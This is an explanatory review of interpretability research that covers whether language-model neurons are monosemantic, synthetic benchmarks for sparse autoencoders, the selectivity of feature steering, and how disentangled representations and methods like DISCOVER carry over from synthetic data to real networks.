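In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the neurons of large language models can be studied one by one. Until recently, most researchers thought these neurons were too mixed for that, a view that Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish.

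That view owed much to InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers attributed this to superposition, which results from having too few neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. In versions with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions didn't mix unrelated concepts either, but their neurons were broader. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger version had several for particular kinds of car.

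In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

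The essay acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes this as a neuron growing offshoots, like a branch, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs. With a synthetic dataset, researchers can use the list of factors to settle such questions in advance, but nobody has such a list for Qwen3-32B.

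Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on this judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron's role. With the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison was with random text, so a description that said only "Colorado" would easily pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. A more demanding test simulated a neuron by predicting its strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some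 neurons have several unrelated roles.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, extends the first of these measurements to 23 open models, counting the neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out one block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

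These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they make the claim less useful, because nobody can read an explanation of a single token that involves 286,000 neurons, however clear each one is. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that neurons that make sense on ordinary text may not make sense on the unfamiliar inputs safety researchers care most about, such as jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

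Other studies support the case for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained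 classifiers.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata conceded that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

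*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* separates two questions that are also conflated in this dispute: whether individual neurons respond to several concepts, and whether a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In a rotated two-concept code, each neuron responds to both concepts, but there is no superposition because there are as many neurons as concepts. So even if superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, concepts may still fail to line up with neurons.

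Goodfire's findings are compatible with those of Saha and colleagues, partly because they studied different parts of a network. Goodfire examined the hidden neurons of a transformer's blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For language models, Saha and colleagues examined the output of a whole layer, averaged over the tokens of a sentence, where there is less reason to expect single units to be special.

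A neuron with one clear function can still combine several concepts. Suppose a network has one unit for each of the 18 made-up words in Lovering and Pavlick's pictures. The "dax" unit is perfectly interpretable, but it combines information about layout, shape and stroke. Six of the 18 words refer to ovals, so removing the concept "oval" means changing at least six units. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

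## Testing language models and the tools that extract features

A neuron can have one clear function and still be only one of many neurons that represent a concept. Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping to find a separate feature for each concept. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the results, so researchers test autoencoders on codes and sentences they build from known concepts.

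### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder trains on a language model's codes while the model itself stays fixed. Its encoder turns a code x into a longer list of features f, and its decoder rebuilds the code from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the layer's space. The rebuilt code is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant. In the standard design, training minimises the average of

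‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt code. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to 0 for any one input. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The activity penalty helps choose between a code and its rotations, which independence alone can't do. Suppose shape and colour have perpendicular directions of length 1, and only shape is active, at strength 1. A feature along the shape direction needs an activity of 1 to rebuild this code. Two features at 45 degrees on either side of that direction need 0.71 each, so the penalty rises from λ to 1.41λ. The true directions have a lower penalty as long as concepts are seldom active together.

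Related concepts are often active together. Suppose a model represents most dogs as d and golden retrievers as d + g, where d and g are perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction has a penalty of 2λ for a golden retriever. It could instead represent golden retrievers with a single feature along d + g, with an activity of 1.41, and use its "dog" feature only for other dogs. This still reconstructs every representation perfectly but reduces the penalty to 1.41λ, so training favours it. The "dog" feature then stays off for golden retrievers, which researchers call absorption. They can detect this problem in a test with planted features, but not from the loss.

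### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates codes directly from planted features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. The standard version has 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, and produces each code in four steps.

1. Draw a normally distributed number for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature switches on if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should be on 5% of the time, for example, the threshold is 1.64.
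2. Draw a strength for every feature that is on, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Apply the hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which "golden retriever" might sit below "dog" and "dog" below "animal". A feature stays on only if its parent is on, no two children of the same parent can be on together, and a child's strength grows with its parent's.
4. Multiply the direction of each remaining feature by its strength, and add up the results and a constant.

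The generator raises the probabilities in the first step to make up for features the hierarchy switches off. The most common feature is on about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%, and on average 34 features are on at once. Superposition comes from fitting so many directions into 768 dimensions. For a typical feature, the nearest other direction has a cosine similarity of 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular.

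Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 features each on 200 million codes. They varied the average number of active features from 15 to 45 and used five random seeds for each setting.

| Design | How it limits activity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | penalises total activity | matched the true directions best only when the strength of each feature varied a lot |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each feature | close to BatchTopK |
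| BatchTopK | keeps the strongest activities in a batch of inputs | in between on both reconstruction and feature quality |
| Matryoshka | works like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features must also rebuild the code by themselves | best features, poor reconstruction |
| Matching pursuit | picks features one at a time, each to fit what is left of the code | best reconstruction, poor features |

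Matching pursuit shows why reconstruction is a bad measure of feature quality. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its match with the true features got worse, because it was fitting the overlap between directions.

The F1 score measures feature quality by combining false alarms and misses, and it is 1 if a feature is active exactly when its true counterpart is. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the codes contained information that the autoencoders did not isolate.

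The other measure is a version of MCC that compares directions by cosine similarity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of the same five designs on the benchmark, and nearly all scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The best match for a random direction would be about 0.16, so these autoencoders learned a great deal. But even a cosine similarity of 0.79 means the learned direction is 38 degrees from the true one.

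An autoencoder with 4,096 features can give at most a quarter of the true features one of their own. Both averages leave out the rest, so neither measures the share of true features recovered. Korznikov and colleagues measured that share in their test with 3,200 planted features. Only TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, did better than the 7–9% reported earlier, recovering 43%. All four designs found mainly the most frequent features. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance.

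Matryoshka did best in SynthSAEBench but was among the designs that recovered 7–9% in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. One possible reason is that they used only 100 dimensions, so a feature's direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the nearest other direction. Their features also had no hierarchy, and Matryoshka's nested design suits hierarchical features. A ranking from one synthetic dataset may therefore not hold for another.

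### A lower-bound test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, a "controlled lower-bound test". Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a direction and that a code is a sum of directions. This may be false for language models, but the benchmark's data is built to make it true. They argue that if a design fails on this data, it shouldn't be expected to work on a language model. They conclude that current failures are due to the autoencoders and their training, and that researchers can't simply blame the assumption about directions.

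This argument is convincing for designs that fail because of hierarchy or correlation, but less so for those that fail because of overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and that even trillions of features would overlap less in a model with the larger dimensions common today. A design could therefore do badly on the benchmark and better on a large model. Limiting autoencoders to 4,096 features also makes them more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this limit as realistic, since a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder. They acknowledge that nobody knows how strongly a real model's features correlate, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

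Even so, the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders learn good features despite poor reconstruction, and probes outperform autoencoders. This makes the benchmark useful for investigating the cause of a failure, but a design that does well on it still needs testing on a language model.

### Checking the usual scores against planted features

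On real models, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores such as those in SAEBench. Chanin calculated synthetic versions of three of these scores for the 35 autoencoders and for a perfect one built from the true features.

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a handful of features, tracked the autoencoders' true quality fairly well, and its rank correlation with MCC reached 0.87 on one set of tasks. But on tasks about single features, nearly all the autoencoders scored above 0.99 at the usual setting, so the score barely distinguished better autoencoders from worse ones.

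The other two scores test separation by deleting features, and both did badly. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other classes still work. Its rank correlation with MCC was −0.03 at the standard setting. Spurious correlation removal deletes the features for a misleading attribute, such as gender in a probe for profession. This score ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either score.

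In another check, Chanin took an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature had some other feature's direction.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Predicting activity from written descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL (editing one attribute without changing others) | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The first two scores depend only on when features are active, so the shuffling did not affect them. RAVEL uses the decoder to change the model's code, for example to alter which country the model associates with a city without altering the language. A feature can therefore detect a concept accurately even if adding its direction to the code changes something unrelated.

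### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested both detection and control on the same features. Their sentences, generated from a grammar, vary in four concepts and include a separate test set of 1,007.

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | active, passive |
| Tense | present, past |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | news, science, fantasy, other |

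The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. The researchers ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four types of autoencoder on the resulting codes. The first two were the standard type, called ReLU, and Top-K. The features of the third, SpADE, respond to how close a code is to a learned point. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the difference between the codes of two sentences.

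For comparison, they used the models' own units, linear probes trained on the labels, autoencoders with random weights, and published autoencoders trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They did not use an untrained language model as a control.

To see how correlation affects each method, they oversampled positive sentences about science in the training data, with correlations of up to 1. The test sentences stayed uncorrelated. Probes and SpADE kept a steady MCC up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. Probes still had the highest MCC, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation reached 0.9. SSAEs stayed steady up to 1. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, probes again did best but dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

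The steady result for SSAEs at a correlation of 1 doesn't prove that they separated the two concepts. Under the looser version of MCC used to score them, a feature that blends two concepts equally can still score 0.71. An autoencoder whose MCC was already well below 1 could merge "science" and "positive" with little effect on its score. In the published examples of steered text, autoencoders trained at a correlation of 1 tended to change several concepts at once.

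The published autoencoders did about as well as those trained on the synthetic sentences, and much better at finding past tense. Researchers may not need special data for each concept if they have enough ordinary text. But Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when researchers already know which concepts they want to find.

The DCI-ES scores show why the MCCs were far from perfect. All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness (compactness). Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues trained probes on limited numbers of features, accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features, though with the ReLU autoencoders it was still rising at 50.

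The ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse. Only about half their features were inactive for a typical input, compared with more than 99% in the published autoencoders. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the autoencoders that researchers normally use.

### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

Because disentanglement was high, Mueller and colleagues expected clean steering. They thought that if steering failed, it would be because the feature had too little effect on its own concept, which other features also carried. They tested these expectations.

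1. For each of the 11 concept values, find the feature whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Set that feature to five times its highest activity in the training data, and decode the features into a new code.
3. Add back the part of the original code that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that reconstruction errors can't affect the result.
4. Run the rest of the model, and use probes on its final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value.

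Log-odds are ln[p/(1 − p)], so a rise from 50% to 73% is a change of 1. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the researcher steers the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|,

where j runs over the values of all other concepts. A feature for "past" is therefore not penalised for making "present" less likely. Selectivity asks whether a feature affects only its own concept, and independence whether a concept responds only to its own feature.

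Here is an invented example with one value from each of three concepts.

| Feature steered | Change in past | Change in passive | Change in positive | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 6 | 1 | −2 | 6/3 = 2 |
| Passive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Positive | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 |
| Independence | 6/4 = 1.5 | 3/3 = 1 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | |

The "passive" feature changes tense as much as voice, so an engineer who used it to make a sentence passive would risk changing the tense too. The scores have no upper limit because their formulas leave the target out of the denominators. Mueller and colleagues describe the denominators as sums over a whole row or column, which would cap the scores at 1, but some of their published scores are above 1.

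The table gives their average scores, with the correlation between "science" and "positive" in the autoencoders' training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
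| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

These scores look worse than they are, because each denominator adds up the effects on seven to nine other values. A feature that changed every value equally would score 0.11 to 0.14. A selectivity of 0.84 means the average side effect is roughly 15% of the intended effect, and a selectivity of 0.25 means it is roughly half. The sum also counts a change in voice twice, since "active" becomes less likely whenever "passive" becomes more likely.

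Still, side effects of this size contradict the prediction. Steering usually changed the target concept, but it changed other concepts too. A few features did much better than average, with a highest selectivity of 1.29 and a highest independence of 1.67. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, and several scores were higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1.

The contrast between the steering results and the DCI-ES scores makes sense because the two tests use different halves of the autoencoder. Disentanglement depends on which inputs activate a feature, while steering depends on the feature's direction and how later layers use it. The mixed code from earlier sections has the same gap between reading a concept and changing it.

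Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than ordinary text, and that they tested only four concepts, all with distinct categories rather than continuous values. They wanted to learn when and why steering fails, and leave measuring how often it fails to work with larger benchmarks. Both models are very small by 2026 standards. The steering results cover only autoencoders trained on the synthetic sentences, so they don't show whether the published autoencoders, or the directions found by probes, would have steered more cleanly.

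### Why effects can add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once, at five strengths. They call two features disjoint if the effects add:

change from steering both = change from steering i alone + change from steering j alone.

The sum of the features' separate effects predicted their combined effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 across all three types of autoencoder, both models and both correlation levels. So the features hardly interacted, even though each one disturbed unrelated concepts.

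The invented table shows how both can be true. If the effects add, steering "past" and "passive" together changes past by 6 + 3 = 9, passive by 1 + 3 = 4 and positive by −2 + 1 = −1. The prediction is exact, yet the "past" feature still affects voice and the "passive" feature still affects tense. Additivity means only that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on whether the other is being steered, so it can hold whatever numbers are in the table. Selectivity also requires the numbers off the diagonal to be small.

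Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a linear approximation that helps to explain why effects can add up and still spill over. If an engineer adds a small amount α of direction d to a code, a later feature with activity φ changes by about

α ∇φ · d,

where ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises fastest. Two such changes add up. But the later feature stays the same only if ∇φ is perpendicular to d, and a language model has far too many features for all of them to be perpendicular to one another.

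Setting a feature to five times its maximum is a large change, so it is surprising that the effects added so well. For SSAEs, though, this largely follows from the set-up. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the probes also measure the effect, so none of the model's nonlinear steps come between the change and the measurement. The other autoencoders work on the middle layer, with half the model still to run, so their results are better evidence that the model responds almost linearly.

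Additivity is useful in practice even without selectivity. An engineer who has measured all the side effects could steer several features together so that the unwanted effects cancel, just as moving both units of the mixed code in the right proportions changes only shape. But this works only for side effects that have been measured, and a real model has many more than four concepts.

Duan tried to predict which features would steer a model with few side effects, using 300 features in each of four models. The predictors included how much other features crowd a feature's direction and how often they are active at the same time as it. On new text, the features predicted to steer cleanly caused fewer side effects in GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit was weaker in Gemma-2-2B and unconfirmed in Pythia-70M. The most useful predictor differed between models, so the analysis would have to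 be repeated for each new model. Duan counted side effects as changes in other features rather than in labelled concepts, so some may be harmless, such as activity in another feature for the same concept.

### Features that detect and features that control

Mueller and colleagues chose the features to steer by their correlation with a concept in the input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which shares an author with the study, raises an objection to this choice. It distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model write about it.

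To tell them apart, they first find the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most if they apply the model's final output step directly to it. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model continues the prompt "In my experience," and take the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. The score is the change in

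(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the token's rank, V the size of the vocabulary and p the token's probability.

Among 6,800 features from two Gemma-2 models, those with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in the late ones. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to 0. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

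Arad and colleagues then used the output score to select features for AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues. The benchmark scores text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following instructions and including the intended concept. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
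| The same features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with the older results. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gain was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the other methods' averages include them. Selecting features clearly helps, but these figures probably overstate how much.

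Shi and colleagues describe later work that supports the general point. When Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the benchmark's automatic labels with supervised labelling and selection, autoencoder steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better.

Failing to choose output features could explain weak steering, but choosing them doesn't seem to prevent side effects. Mueller and colleagues repeated their test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final layer, calculated as each feature's activity times the gradient of the probe's output. Steering became much stronger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. AxBench results can't show whether steering avoids side effects either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the benchmark doesn't explicitly measure changes in other concepts. A method could score well on it while changing tense or sentiment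 in every sentence.

Steering several features at once might be more selective, since each concept was spread over about ten, but the choice of features would matter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked features eventually stopped helping or made steering worse, and that some partly random selections did better than the top-ranked set. Some functions may not be steerable with any fixed set of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) finds that features involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt push the output in different directions depending on the word being copied.

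## From synthetic data to real data

A representation, a method or a conclusion might carry over from synthetic data to real data, and each needs its own evidence. An engineer might train a network on synthetic pictures and use its learned representation on photographs. A researcher might take a method that recovered planted concepts and apply it to a network without planted concepts. A reader might generalize a conclusion, such as "networks keep shape and colour apart", to all networks. A representation can fail on photographs even if the method that produced it is sound. Researchers using a sound method may also find that a large model arranges its concepts quite differently from a toy one.

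### Reusing a trained code

MPI3D includes two simulations, one realistic and one simplified, alongside its photographs so that researchers can test this kind of reuse. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* trained 270 networks, using six methods, five settings and three seeds on each of the three versions. Codes learned from either simulation separated the factors poorly in the photographs.

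The choice of method and settings carried over better. A network with the settings that did best in the realistic simulation beat a randomly chosen network on the photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the best settings from the simplified simulation. Both figures are well above what Locatello and colleagues got when they moved settings between unrelated datasets, so sharing the same factors probably helps. The extra realism brought no visible benefit, though with three seeds the difference between 72% and 78% may be chance.

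In *On the transfer of disentangled representations in realistic settings*, Dittadi, Träuble, Locatello and colleagues (2021) used a more complex scene with correlated factors. Their dataset has a million simulated images and over 1,800 labelled photographs of the same set-up. They found that a network's disentanglement was a good predictor of how well its code worked on tasks outside the training distribution. But in both studies, the simulation closely copied the real scene.

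In 2024, Dapueto and colleagues used target datasets that had not served as models for the synthetic data. For each source dataset, they trained 20 Ada-GVAE networks (ten seeds at each of two penalty strengths) on pairs of images that differ in one factor. They ran the target images through the encoder and trained a classifier to predict each target factor, either from the whole code or from the single unit that best encoded that factor according to their OMES score. They then fine-tuned the networks on the target images for 50,000 steps, without labels or pairs, and repeated the test.

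| Source and target | Guessing | Whole code, before → after fine-tuning | One unit per factor, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites to coloured dSprites | 12% | 68.1% → 71.3% | 57.8% → 58.5% |
| dSprites to noisy dSprites | 12% | 30.0% → 47.3% | 25.8% → 38.4% |
| Coloured dSprites to 100 objects on a turntable | 5% | 24.5% → 34.9% | 14.9% → 14.6% |
| Coloured dSprites to household objects | 9% | 50.1% → 51.4% | 28.5% → 28.8% |

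The last two targets are photographs. The accuracies are averaged over factors but vary widely between them. For the household objects, the whole code identified the right category out of 51 in 86% of cases, the camera height in 64%, and the object's pose in 0.3%, which is no better than guessing among 263 values. The source shapes are flat, so the networks were never trained on objects turning in three dimensions. Using Shapes3D as the source did not help with pose on the turntable photographs either.

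Realism again mattered less than one might expect. Networks trained on the turntable photographs did about as well on the household objects (48.3% with the whole code) as networks trained on coloured dSprites. But adding noise to the background of dSprites reduced accuracy far more than adding colour did. Accuracy on horizontal position was 76% with coloured shapes and 18% with a noisy background.

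### Why readability survives better

Separation fared worse than readability. DCI disentanglement, which measures modularity, was 0.43 on coloured dSprites and 0.08 on the household objects. MIG, which measures compactness, was 0.34 on coloured dSprites and 0.02 on the household objects.

Suppose a network has the clean code on its source data, but in photographs its shape unit also responds to colour and its colour unit also responds to shape, as in the mixed code from earlier sections. A linear probe trained on the photographs can learn new weights to separate the two factors, but a classifier that receives only one unit cannot subtract the other factor. Retraining the probe therefore restores readability but does not improve modularity or compactness, which depend on the code itself.

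Fine-tuning changes the code, but it mainly trains the network to reconstruct images. Without pairs or labels, little pushes the network to give a new factor its own unit. Colour, for example, never varied in dSprites. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of predicting colour from 31% to 66% with the whole code, but only from 26% to 33% with one unit. The network had learned to represent colour but spread it over several units.

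Reading 51 categories from a single unit's activation requires the network to arrange them along a line, so some of the loss from using one unit reflects a poor choice of test. This can't explain the results for DCI disentanglement, which allows a factor to occupy several units.

Dapueto and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning almost always helps and never does harm, but their tables show a few small losses. On the household objects, fine-tuning networks trained on coloured dSprites lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.08 to 0.06. The main tables also include no untrained encoder for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the readability comes from training on synthetic pictures.

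### Plankton, yeast and human cells

Photographs of objects come with some labelled factors, whereas the four sets of cell images used in *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) have labels for cell type but not for factors such as texture or scale. The researchers generated a source dataset to suit these images, Texture-dSprites, which adds seven colours and five textures to the original dSprites shapes. They gave their networks 768 features instead of pixels. The features came from DINO, a vision model that had learned from photographs without labels, and the networks compressed them into ten units.

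The table shows how often a small neural network identified the type of cell from the ten-unit code and from the original features.

| Images | Types | Code before fine-tuning | Code after fine-tuning | Original 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 10 | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| Plankton, WHOI collection | 15 | 52% | 63% | 97% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 4 | 85% | 90% | 97% |
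| Human cervical cells | 5 | 63% | 73% | 95% |

The researchers attribute the loss in the last column to making the code interpretable. But the code has 10 numbers and the original has 768, so compression alone could account for much of the loss. A ten-unit code trained without trying to separate factors would have been a fairer comparison.

The cells had no factor labels, so the researchers measured separation by running the synthetic shapes back through the fine-tuned networks. OMES was 0.55 before fine-tuning and stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 afterward. Networks trained on pixels started at the same level but fell to between 0.31 and 0.49. The DCI disentanglement results are less clear, because the pixel networks started higher (0.62 against 0.44) and were still ahead on two of the four datasets after fine-tuning.

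Both scores show that the networks can still separate the factors of synthetic shapes after training on cells, but not that they separate the same factors in cells. The best evidence that they do comes from the lensless plankton images, where outlines of each organism made it possible to compute some properties directly. The unit for scale had a correlation of −0.91 with the organism's area, and the unit for colour −0.72 with its average redness. The signs of these correlations don't matter. The unit for shape less closely matched its counterpart, a measure of how few dents the outline has.

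The researchers also tested a practical use by leaving one species, *Arcella vulgaris*, out of training. The classifier then confidently labelled it as *Euplotes eurystomus*. In the code, the two species were close in colour and scale but far apart in shape and texture. A biologist could see from the differences in shape and texture that the label was suspect.

### Taking a method from toy networks to large ones

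A method can be valid on real networks even if no code transfers, because researchers apply it afresh to each network. But they no longer have the ground truth that synthetic data provides, so they need another way to check the answer. For instance, when Saha and colleagues moved from recurrent networks to vision models, they looked up neighbours instead of deleting subspaces.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied their method, DISCOVER, first to networks that rearrange letters and then to large language models. They wanted to know how a network's representation records which concept fills which role, which is needed to distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

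DISCOVER assumes that a code pairs each item, called a filler, with a role, such as subject or object. The code should then be close to

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The subject then fills the first column of the grid and the object the second. With cats as the subject, the columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and with dogs as the subject they are the other way round. Adding the word vectors would give (4, 3) in both cases.

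The method has three steps.

1. Propose a set of roles, such as each letter's position counted from both ends of the list.
2. Train the vectors, W and b so that the formula reproduces the network's codes.
3. Replace the codes with the formula's output, run the rest of the network, and count how often the answer is right.

McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With positions counted from both ends, the network's answer was still right more than 99% of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97% of the time in the other. When every letter had the same role, the formula did badly, as expected, because these tasks depend on order. It did well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

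They also built networks whose structure they knew, which is the closest the study comes to testing the formula against known answers. They trained the formula without some letter-position pairs, such as C in third place, then tested it on those pairs. The formula worked on the missing pairs when the network combined letters and positions systematically, and failed when the network stored each pair as a separate item.

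For language models, McCoy and colleagues first examined the code for the full stop after a list or sentence in seven models. These models have no separate decoder for this code, so the researchers trained one to reconstruct the sentence, as a substitute for ground truth. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right with both the real codes and the formula's. For more complex sentences, it was often much better with the formula's codes than with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models have the proposed structure in a noisy form. But such a decoder, like a probe, can't show that the model itself uses the information.

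They therefore turned to a model's own answers. In GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the codes for the input in every layer while the model did arithmetic, syllogisms, code execution and three grammar tasks. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. These roles are numerous, so the formula might have succeeded only because it had many numbers to adjust. However, in the letter networks, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21, which is some evidence against this explanation.

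The edits are more convincing. The researchers changed part of an input by subtracting the formula's vector for one pair and adding the vector for another. Changing 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4", for example, should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98% of the time. The researchers could also move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

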